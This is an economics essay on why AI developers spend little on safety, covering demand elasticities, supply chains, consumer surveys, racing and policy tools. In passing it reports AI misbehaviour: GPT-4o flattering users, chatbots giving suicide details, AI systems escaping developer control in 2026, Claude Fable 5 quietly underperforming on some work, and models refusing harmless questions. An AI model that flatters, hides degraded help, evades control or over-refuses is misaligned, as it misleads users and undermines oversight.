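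When buyers can't judge safety, a developer may do better to spend on its image than on safety. In the example, a 1% increase in the safety budget improves perceived safety by only 0.04% (0.2 × 0.2). If a publicity campaign that costs the same improves it by 0.1%, a developer interested only in sales will choose the campaign. The Dorfman–Steiner condition applies equally to both kinds of spending, even though only one makes the model safer.

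### Diminishing returns

The link from spending to actual safety weakens when improvements become harder to find. Tsoy assumes that accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety data, in line with research on how models improve with more training data. For each unit a firm produces, accidents that more safety data could prevent cost

b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data. A 1% increase in the data reduces this cost by about β percent, so β plays the part of the elasticity of actual safety to spending. With β at 0.2, the value in the example, a firm needs 32 times as much data to halve its accident costs. With β at 1, it needs only twice as much.

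This curve fits errors that become steadily rarer with more training. Research on a problem that nobody knows how to solve may achieve nothing for years and then a great deal at once. A new design can also change the returns suddenly, as Anthropic's cheaper classifiers did. A developer that expects such a breakthrough may reasonably spend more than current returns justify.

### Harm to people who are not customers

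Even perfectly informed buyers would pay little to prevent some kinds of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI to produce material for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. These harms are well documented, but systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. The victim is usually someone other than the customer, and the customer may be the offender. When the customer is the offender, a safeguard against fraud loses the developer a sale, so sales to that group of buyers fall as safety improves.

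Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year, saves the developer's customers $0.5 million, and saves other people $10 million. Customers who care only about themselves would pay at most $0.5 million for it. A developer that considers only its sales will not build it, although it would prevent $10.5 million of harm. Better information for buyers would not help, because the $0.5 million already includes everything they would gain.

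Some people pay for benefits to others. Amir and colleagues cite a 2002 OECD study that put the share of "green consumers" in member countries at 27%. They also cite evidence that people overstate in surveys what they would pay for green products, and that they pay more willingly when a product also offers them a private benefit, such as better health or taste. Buyers of organic food often care more about their own health than about the environment. If AI buyers behave similarly, they will pay more for product safeguards than for frontier-risk research.

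Laws and bad publicity can turn harm to others into a cost for the company. A developer that expects a lawsuit or a boycott after an accident has a commercial reason to prevent it, even if its customers would not have paid for prevention. But the lost sales and fines may still be much smaller than the harm.

### Safety in an AI supply chain

Many people use an AI model through another company's product, so their demand for safety reaches the developer only indirectly. Tsoy models this with one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. An agency's chatbot sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays penalties. The provider bears none of these losses, but it can charge more for access to a safer model.

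The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

The provider's data make the model safer for all the firms, but each firm's own data suit its particular task better.

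Tsoy finds that firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the combined profit of the firms and the provider. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, although its rivals have lost them. Under Tsoy's formulas, if β is 1 and the firms' products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each of two firms has 15% more safety data behind its system than would maximise combined profit. With five firms, the excess is 53%.

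Adding competitors can nevertheless make each product less safe. In the same example, going from two firms to five reduces the safety data behind each firm's system by 17%, because each firm sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. With five firms, the amount of data is also about 3% below the best level for consumers and companies together, even without counting accidents' direct harm to consumers. Competition therefore raises safety investment only relative to the level that would suit the industry.

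The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it keeps half of what each firm gains from access to the model, charges a flat subscription, and needs n units of safety data to substitute for √n units of the firms' own data. As long as the firms also do some training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise combined profit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but they never offer to because each bargains alone.

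In this situation the firms make up the shortfall with their own data. Their products are as safe as before, but the industry spends more than necessary on safety. However, the products can be less safe if it would have been best for the provider to do all the training. The provider also has less reason to invest when it charges by the token, since higher fees per token lead the firms to produce less. Developers commonly charge programmers this way.

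In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would not change safety investment. The provider would charge higher fees to cover it. The provider's lack of direct responsibility therefore matters less than it might seem, but this result depends on the two sides being able to bargain over both fees and safety.

Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers, in which competition lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. Firms and providers pair up before the providers decide how safe to make their models, so a provider cannot attract new customers by being safer. In the Dorfman–Steiner calculation, demand for safety affects the safety budget through those new customers. If firms can compare models before pairing up, competition could raise safety investment.

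Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Setting b, the cost of accidents, very high would not extend the model to cover them, because its approximations require b to be small. The model also leaves out harm that costs neither the firms nor the provider anything. It therefore describes product safeguards and gives little guidance about frontier-risk research.

### Managers who ignore small budgets

A defender of the small-share claim can give up Marshall's mechanism and appeal to managers' limited attention instead. Executives who oversee tens of billions of dollars in spending may not reconsider 1% of it every time buyers' wishes change, much as Henderson's clothing makers ignored the price of thread. Safety spending would then respond weakly to demand because it was small, an effect that the Dorfman–Steiner condition does not include.

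The argument is plausible for small changes in demand. In the $40 billion example, if ε_S rises by a tenth, the most profitable safety budget rises from $400 million to $440 million. A developer that keeps its budget at $400 million loses about $2 million a year in profit (440 × ln 1.1 − 40, in millions), and working out the right budget might cost more than that. But if ε_S doubles, keeping the old budget loses about $155 million a year (800 × ln 2 − 400). Few managers would knowingly ignore that loss, though they might not know about it if they had never measured ε_S.

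A developer's attention depends more on the amount of money at stake than on its share of the total. A start-up with revenue of $40 million and the same elasticities would lose only about $155,000 a year by ignoring a doubling of ε_S. Inattention therefore explains a weak response better for small developers than for the large ones whose budgets people usually have in mind.

The defender can also point out that if safety spending doubled from 1% of revenue to 2%, most observers would still call it a minor expense. Reaching 10% at the same margin would take an ε_S of 0.2, ten times the value in the example, so ordinary changes in buyers' tastes are unlikely to make safety a major part of a developer's budget. This is a good argument about the size of the budget, but doubling is still a strong response to demand in percentage terms.

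A small cost share also makes extra safety cheap to supply, which counts against the inattention argument. Doubling a budget that makes up 1% of costs raises total costs by only 1%. Extra safety might cost more if every developer wanted it at once, since they would compete for the same researchers and drive up their pay. It is also expensive if it delays a release. In the earlier calculation for Anthropic, four weeks of lost sales could cost more than the safety budget for a whole quarter. The argument that extra safety is cheap therefore works best for safeguards that a developer can add without delaying a release or hiring scarce specialists.

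Inattention and weak demand should produce different patterns over time. If managers ignore small changes, safety budgets will stay flat for long periods and then jump when an accident or the loss of a major customer forces a review. If managers pay attention but sales respond only weakly to safety, budgets will grow with revenue, remaining a small and fairly steady percentage of it.

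## Checking the explanation against what firms have done

No leading AI developer seems to publish its safety spending year by year, so outsiders can't use budgets to tell whether managers are inattentive or demand is weak. For the same reason, nobody has shown that safety budgets respond weakly to buyers. The available evidence covers what people say they want, what they buy, and how developers react to pressure.

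### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans want safer AI. In a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9% preferred speed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that majorities said AI was advancing too quickly.

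These answers are about public policy, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing them. Someone can consistently want a law that binds every company and still buy the cheapest chatbot, because one person's subscription would not change the risk the way a law would.

Worried people also keep using the product. In a survey of 1,500 consumers in the United States and Britain for F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), 83.9% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots that they used every week or more. F-Secure sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings. But the survey also found, contrary to that interest, that 51.4% of non-users would stay away even with a strong security guarantee. A developer profits from safety partly by winning customers who would otherwise not buy, and about half of these non-users seem out of reach.

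The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. BetaNews' *AI data transparency shapes shopping behavior* covers a survey about how shops use personal data in AI systems. 
In the survey, 76% of consumers said they would probably switch to a competitor that was open about how it used their data, even at higher prices, but they split 50/50 when they had to choose between the more open brand and the cheapest one.

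### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people pick between products that differ in price and other features, and researchers use their choices to estimate how much they value each feature. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports one conducted in June 2026 with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Six times, each person chose one of two imaginary subscriptions or neither. The subscriptions varied at random in price and in whether people at the company could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers included sponsored content.

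On average, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to keep reviewers out. These are large sums for subscriptions that mostly cost $30 a month or less. Yet only 18% of the same people had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% said they were concerned about it. Zou also left out the "neither" answers when estimating the amounts, so the estimates apply to people who would buy some subscription anyway.

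Ignorance may explain part of the gap. About 60% of users did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more privacy tools, and knowing made a bigger difference than being one point more concerned on a five-point scale.

Privacy differs from safety and is much easier to advertise. It is simpler for a company to promise that no employee will read a conversation than to promise that its model will behave well in a one-in-a-million situation. No choice experiment seems to have measured how much consumers would pay for product safeguards or frontier-risk research. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a larger choice experiment with about 5,000 American adults, but the features they list are the type of provider, performance, access conditions and fees.

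The closest substitute is research on trust. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people with more trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI service (odds ratio 1.52). Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly related to the amount. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) found that certification labels increased adoption by increasing trust. If these results carry over to real purchases, a developer with a safer product should expect more customers rather than a higher price per customer.

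### What people buy

Purchase data are less encouraging. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) followed the card payments of 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. By the end, 2.9% of them were paying for at least one major AI service. Only 20–45% of a provider's customers were still paying after a year, so customers can easily leave over a developer's conduct, but they often leave for other reasons.

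Better models and lower prices attract paying AI users. According to TechCentral.ie's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026), Egan and colleagues found that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the proportion of its rival's customers who started paying for it rose by about 25%. They also estimated that a 10% price rise cuts demand by 46%.

That is a price elasticity of 4.6, far above the 1.4 used so far for one developer, which came mainly from programmers and companies. For consumer subscriptions, if product safeguards are 5% of costs and very hard to replace (σ = 0.1), the higher figure raises the own-price elasticity of derived demand for them from 0.17 to about 0.33, so demand is still inelastic. It also lowers the safety spending justified by the Dorfman–Steiner calculation, from 1.4% of revenue to about 0.4% at a safety responsiveness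 of 0.02.

Consumers have also increasingly chosen Google's Gemini, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). Yet among Zou's respondents who used and ranked both Gemini and ChatGPT, 60% trusted ChatGPT more and 40% trusted Gemini more. Gemini has other attractions, such as its close integration with Google's products (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026). People may value trust and still give it up for convenience.

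There is less evidence from business customers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Performance was the main reason for switching. A bank's safety requirements may still matter when it first chooses a supplier, but negotiated contracts are private, so it is hard to know how often customers choose a supplier because of safety.

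### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. Some posted examples of it approving of plainly bad or dangerous decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI responded to customer pressure within days, but customers had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users had seemed to like the new version in trials before the release. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It later promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let such problems block a launch. The visible change was to a product, and OpenAI gave no figure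 for any extra spending.

In August, customers pushed the other way. On August 7, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users found the new model cold, and some said the change felt like losing a friend. The next day, Altman said paying subscribers could have the old model back, and they had it within a week. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

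Some people wanted GPT-4o for its writing, or because they had built their work around it, rather than for its flattery. Even so, a small group of determined customers got OpenAI to reverse a decision that had made the product safer in one respect. OpenAI responded quickly to customers in both episodes, but its responses did not consistently favour safety.

### Teenagers and lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how companies respond to AI incidents, records the allegation that ChatGPT gave him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI said it was working on easier access to emergency services, ways to reach trusted contacts, and stronger protections for teenagers. The study classified these longer-term changes as "announced only". OpenAI introduced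 parental controls about five weeks after the lawsuit.

Character.ai took longer to respond. A mother sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her son. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that it barred users under 18 a year later, after further lawsuits. Excluding a group of customers directly reduces sales, so this response was more expensive than adding a setting, although it would not necessarily appear in a safety budget.

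Parents and their lawyers drove both changes, and the publicity must have worried the companies' other customers, so fear of damages is hard to separate from fear of lost sales. The pressure continued after the new controls. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

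### From ChatGPT to Claude

The largest public test of whether customers will leave a developer on principle came in February 2026. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). The label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar government contractors from working with it. Anthropic refused the demand. OpenAI then took over a contract worth up to $200 million, and some ChatGPT users called for a boycott, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

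*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily estimates from the data company Sensor Tower. American users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Claude's in-app subscription revenue grew 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday, so some of the new users paid.

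The effect on ChatGPT was much smaller than the rise in deletions suggests. Its daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday, but were only 2% below the previous week. Claude's daily users grew about 27% over three days. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's worldwide, so if the ratio was similar in the United States, Claude gained the equivalent of about half a percent of ChatGPT's users.

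Claude was also growing for other reasons. Anthropic had run Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* reports that the app ranked 42nd before those ads and in the top ten from then on. In Lee's figures, it ranked more than 20 places lower on February 22 than a week later, so the two accounts disagree about how far it had already risen. Anthropic also released Claude 4.6 that month. Card data in The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) show consumer spending on Claude turning upwards around the end of 2025, before the dispute.

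Estimates of the lasting gain differ too. The number of consumers paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and June in the data behind The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). In the study by Egan and colleagues, it tripled between January and April, to 0.5% of American consumers, when 2.4% paid OpenAI. Even if all of those new customers had left OpenAI because of the Pentagon contract, OpenAI would have lost only about an eighth of its paying customers, and the true share was probably far lower.

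Within days, Altman announced changes to the contract to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Customers, employees and journalists had all objected, so the changes can't be attributed to the boycott alone. No evidence links the episode to the company's safety budget. Still, some people acted to prevent harm that would fall mainly on others, which we would not expect from ordinary accounts of consumer demand.

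### Customers who want fewer safeguards

In that dispute, a large customer was also pressing a developer to loosen its limits. Anthropic gave up government revenue, and a competitor was ready to take the contract. A buyer who objects to a restriction can therefore weaken it across the industry even if the first developer keeps it.

Smaller customers complain about safeguards as well. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the documentation that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models and would not tell users when it did so. Ready, who runs a small travel app with its own AI components, objected in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that a business could no longer tell whether a bad answer came from a confused model or a hidden restriction. Anthropic said the measure affected 0.03% of developers.

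The complaint is reasonable, and it shows a conflict between two kinds of safety. A customer wants a reliable tool, while a safeguard against dangerous AI development makes the tool less reliable for some legitimate work. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, made the more ordinary complaint that recent Claude models too often treated harmless questions as suspicious, and was already considering Gemini. Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, reports that developers had mixed reactions when the model returned in July with new guardrails. None of these accounts measures how many customers left, but they give a developer a commercial reason to make safeguards more precise, and sometimes to remove them.

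### The alarm of September 2026

Public concern about AI grew sharply in September 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. Most of the documented pressure came from voters, employees and donors. Hashim and Irwin report that Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group opposed to AI regulation, after OpenAI staff objected. The group received no new donations that quarter, while groups that favour AI safety raised and spent millions.

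Developers responded partly with proposals. Mills describes leading companies offering more independent oversight and outside evaluation. The clearest increase in cost came from the monitoring that OpenAI had added in August after the hack involving Hugging Face. There is no sign that customers had asked for it.

OpenAI's monitoring is the only one of these episodes with a public figure for a substantial extra safety cost. Product changes often came within days or weeks, but budgets may still have risen, because building parental controls or new tests takes engineers' time that nobody reported. The sample is also biased, because people remember the complaints that made a company act and rarely hear about the many requests that developers ignored.

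### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurants offer a better test because the change in what customers could see came from outside the industry. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C on cards to display in their windows. Inspectors had visited before, but few customers knew the results. Some cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the cards, while others left it voluntary.

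Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores, revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions. They used the different adoption dates to separate the cards' effect from other changes. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

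For a restaurant with revenue of $1 million, the difference between an A and a C was therefore about $67,000 a year in revenue. If 30 cents of each extra dollar remained after paying for food and service, the owner could profitably spend up to $20,000 more a year on hygiene. Customers had presumably disliked dirty kitchens all along, but the cards let them act on that preference.

The result for illness has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) added more years and more types of illness data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards appeared, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. When they ran the same test on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent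 benefit.

Their criticism concerns illness and doesn't affect the revenue estimates, but it does cast doubt on whether better scores meant safer food. Inspection scores bunched just above the threshold for an A, which suggests that some inspectors were generous to restaurants that had nearly earned one. Grades can change what customers buy and what firms do to pass inspections, even if safety doesn't change as much. The same could happen with AI developers if buyers chose models by their scores on a safety test.

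Reputation had already made some restaurants cleaner before the cards were introduced. In a later study, Jin and Leslie found that chain restaurants were cleaner than independent ones in that period, presumably because one dirty branch can damage the reputation of the others. Branches run by franchisees, who bear only part of that damage, were less clean than those the chain owned.

### Airlines after crashes

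Studies have found that airlines suffer only a small commercial penalty for crashes, even though passengers care about crashes more than almost anything else an airline does and suffer the harm themselves. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman examined fatal accidents on US airlines between 1960 and 1985. After an accident, the airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average. Accidents had little or no effect on demand before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and the evidence of an effect afterwards was weak.

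That incentive is small. For an airline worth $5 billion, a 1% loss is $50 million. If extra maintenance reduced the yearly chance of a fatal crash by one in a thousand, shareholders' expected loss would fall by only $50,000 a year.

An average can hide a stronger response to crashes that people blame on the airline. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that share prices fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. Investors could use information about the cause, but passengers have little evidence for comparing airlines, because fatal crashes are so rare that a good record may only reflect luck.

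In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were followed by higher accident rates, especially among the smaller airlines. One explanation is that airlines short of money spend less on safety. Another is that poor management causes both low profits and accidents, although Rose tried to allow for lasting differences between airlines. If the first explanation is right, a developer under financial pressure may cut safety work even if its customers want as much safety as before.

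Airlines are nevertheless extremely safe, in large part because of government rules on maintenance, training and aircraft design rather than passengers' choices. Weak demand for safety is therefore a poor predictor of how much safety an industry provides when something else requires it.

### Competitive racing

A developer that wants to do more safety work may hold back because its rivals will not wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models this. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s. The team with the highest c − s wins the race, and the winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so teams have the strongest reason to neglect it when their capabilities are similar. A team with a large lead can do more safety work and still win.

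A simplified example shows why a small cost does not prevent the problem. Two developers each expect $100 million in profit from a new model. Testing it costs $5 million and takes four weeks. If only one developer tests, it loses $20 million of profit to its rival. Each untested model also costs both developers $10 million in expected damage to the industry's reputation.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
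|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit if it tests | $95 million | $65 million |
| Developer's profit if it skips tests | $110 million | $80 million |

Whatever the rival does, a developer earns $15 million more by skipping the tests. So both skip them and earn $80 million each, although each would have earned $95 million if both had tested. The $5 million cost of the tests hardly affects the decision. A developer that expects to fall behind worries about the four weeks the tests take.

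Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development under different levels of risk. The main result was that falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. But participants in an experiment risk little and do not answer to a board or a regulator.

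OpenAI's policy allows for racing. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But developers do not always race. Anthropic has told investors that it delayed some releases for safety reasons.

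### Which explanation fits

The small-share rule makes no prediction about buyers' wishes, so only its looser, popular version can be compared here with the other three explanations. The four predict strong responses in different circumstances.

| Explanation | Developers should respond strongly when | Developers should respond weakly when |
|---|---|---|
| Small share, in its popular version | safety work is a large part of costs | safety work is a small part of costs |
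| Poor visibility | buyers can see the problem | only tests or rare accidents reveal it |
| Third-party harm | the customer suffers the harm | other people suffer it |
| Competitive racing | the change causes no delay, or rivals must make it too | the developer would fall behind |

The popular version of the explanation, that a small cost makes companies indifferent, fits worst. OpenAI withdrew an update and added parental controls quickly, though both were presumably minor expenses. If the popular version were right, OpenAI should have ignored these demands. It probably acted because the changes were cheap, which would mean that a low cost strengthens a company's response.

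Visibility explains more of the cases. Anyone could see GPT-4o's flattery in an ordinary conversation, whereas a chatbot's failures in a crisis are much harder to notice. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested how chatbots treat people in distress, and counted a trial as high-intensity harm if the replies raised at least five red flags. This happened in 77% of trials with Replika, a companion app, and 85–93% with three Character.ai bots. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10–23% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Warm, understanding replies could still be harmful, so users who judge a chatbot by its warmth may choose a harmful one.

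In these tests the user is the person at risk, so third-party harm can't explain why such large differences persist. Users' difficulty in seeing how safe a product is can explain it, and the restaurant cards suggest that some buyers would respond to a clear grade. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models such a market, where users can't fully verify an AI's quality even after using it and certification is costly. But poor visibility can't be the whole reason, because some people choose a companion for the behaviour that endangers them, as the users who wanted GPT-4o back may have done.

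Third-party harm explains the objections to Claude Fable 5 better. Ready complained because Anthropic had disclosed a safeguard that mainly protects other people. More information led to more pressure against safety, the opposite of what happened with restaurants. The Pentagon boycott is a partial exception because customers acted for other people's benefit, but it drew few users away from ChatGPT.

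Third-party harm is harder to distinguish from racing, since both predict too little frontier-risk research. Their predictions differ when a developer has a comfortable lead. Racing should then ease and leave more room for safety, but customers would still have no reason to pay for it. OpenAI had a strong lead in 2023, when it promised 20% of its compute to controlling future AI and reportedly supplied far less. That fits third-party harm somewhat better, although OpenAI's managers may have felt that rivals were close behind.

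Neither explanation accounts for everything developers do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Few customers would have paid for these safeguards, which could also slow a company down. The companies may have acted out of conviction, fear of liability or the prospect of regulation, none of which would show up in sales figures.

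## Choosing a way to raise safety spending

A government that wants more safety work from AI developers can make the work cheaper, give companies more to gain or lose from how safe their products are, or require the work. A subsidy achieves little if developers barely respond to the price of safety work (a low λ), as does better information for buyers if sales barely respond to safety (a low ε_S). A requirement depends on neither elasticity, but someone has to define safety work and check that companies do it.

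### Subsidies

Suppose a developer does $100 million of safety work a year, and a government starts paying 20% of the bill through a tax credit. The developer's price falls to 80% of its earlier level. If λ is constant, the developer does 0.8^(−λ) times as much safety work. The table uses two values of λ from the earlier examples of an input with a 6% cost share, and a λ of 1 for comparison. Dollar amounts in the table use the price before the subsidy.

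| λ | Safety work done | Paid by the developer | Paid by the government | Government's cost per extra dollar of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.308 | $107.1 million | $85.7 million | $21.4 million | $3.01 |
| 1 | $125.0 million | $100.0 million | $25.0 million | $1.00 |
| 1.892 | $152.5 million | $122.0 million | $30.5 million | $0.58 |

With λ at 0.308, the developer does about 7% more safety work but spends about 14% less of its own money, so most of the government's money replaces what the developer would have spent anyway. With λ at 1.892, safety work rises by about 52% and the developer spends more of its own money too. If a small cost share makes safety work insensitive to price, subsidies would therefore probably be poor value.

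On the earlier rough estimates, λ is about 0.1–0.6 for product safeguards and 1–3 for frontier-risk research, so a subsidy would work better for the research. But that depends on how managers set the budget. If a subsidy cut the price of frontier-risk research by 20%, a founder who spends a fixed sum on it each year would get 25% more research. A developer that has promised to keep a team of a certain size would do no more work and would save 20% of the cost. For a developer that does no such research, a 20% discount may not be enough reason to start.

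A government could avoid paying for existing work by subsidising only what a developer spends above last year's level. In the first row of the table, that would reduce the government's cost from $21.4 million to about $1.4 million. But spending more this year raises the level a developer has to exceed next year, which weakens the incentive.

Subsidies can also end up in researchers' pay. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that American government spending on research raised scientists' wages significantly, because the number of scientists is slow to grow when demand rises. Estimates that ignored this could overstate the effectiveness of research policy by 30–50%. Few people are qualified to do frontier-risk research, so a sudden subsidy for it could also go partly to higher wages.

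Cheaper testing would not stop a race either. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each earned $15 million more by skipping tests that cost $5 million, whatever its rival did. If a government paid the whole $5 million, each developer would still earn $10 million more by skipping the tests.

### Helping buyers judge safety

In the three-link example, a 1% improvement in a model's safety improved buyers' opinion of it by only 0.2%. If audited disclosures raised that to 0.6% and left the other two links unchanged, the safety responsiveness of sales would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. With a price elasticity of 2, the most profitable safety budget would then rise from 1% of revenue to 3%.

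For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, that would raise safety spending from $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion. Because λ is close to one in that model, a government would have to pay about two thirds of the new total to get the same increase with a subsidy, or nearly $0.8 billion a year for this developer alone. Disclosure could be much cheaper, but the tripling of the middle link is only an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured that link for AI.

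Auditors can tell buyers more about how a chatbot behaves by publishing ratings based on tests of the finished product than by disclosing the developer's safety spending. A buyer who learns that a developer uses 4% of its compute for safety research knows little about how its chatbot will treat a distressed teenager. But ratings also give developers a reason to train for the test. When Los Angeles graded restaurants on hygiene, their scores bunched just above the threshold for an A. Raters can make training for the test harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and testing products again after release.

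Ratings would do little to raise spending on frontier-risk research because its benefits go mostly to people who are not customers. Suppose a 1% improvement in perceived safety from such research raises sales by 0.02%, not 0.5%. If the other links stay the same, the most profitable budget is 0.04% of revenue, or $16 million. Tripling the middle link raises that budget to $48 million, which is still only 0.12% of revenue. Some customers may use the ratings to avoid a developer whose safeguards get in their way, as the complaints about Claude Fable 5 suggest.

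### Liability

Liability can give a developer a reason to prevent harm that its customers would not pay to prevent. In an earlier example, a developer would not build a $1 million safeguard that saved its customers $0.5 million and other people $10 million. The developer would break even on the safeguard if it also expected to pay those other people $0.5 million in compensation without it, or 5% of their losses. In the racing example, each developer would stop skipping tests if releasing an untested model added more than $15 million to the damages it expected to pay.

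In October 2023, leading AI researchers asked governments to make companies legally liable for harms from their most advanced systems that the companies could reasonably have foreseen and prevented (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023). Under that standard, a victim may have to show what the developer knew and what it could have done. Many victims of AI-assisted fraud will not know which model the fraudster used. A developer may also avoid studying a risk if the findings could help someone sue.

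Developers will pass some of the cost to buyers. That is partly a benefit, because the price of a product that harms other people then includes some of the cost of that harm. But if courts make mistakes, developers may withdraw useful services or refuse harmless requests.

The main difficulty with using liability for catastrophes is that a company can lose no more than it is worth, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose an AI system has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion has an expected loss of only $0.5 billion a year, so liability gives it at most a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Liability would give the developer no incentive to prevent an accident that also destroyed the courts.

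Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount that insurers could pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should also award punitive damages for smaller accidents when the company's conduct had risked an uninsurable disaster. The company would then pay for some of that risk while it still had the money. This would only work if dangerous systems tended to cause smaller accidents first.

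### Required minimums

A minimum share would require developers to use a set fraction of their research money or compute for safety. The researchers who asked for liability in 2023 also wanted companies and governments to devote at least one third of AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use. A group of Chinese and Western scientists made a similar request to leading developers in a statement published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. A third of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 would have cost about $1.4 billion, compared with the $246 million implied by its 6% figure.

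Other numbers come from analogies. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers use 25% of their compute for safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is the midpoint of an estimate that safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs. The nuclear share is a poor guide to AI because the right share depends on what extra safety work would achieve.

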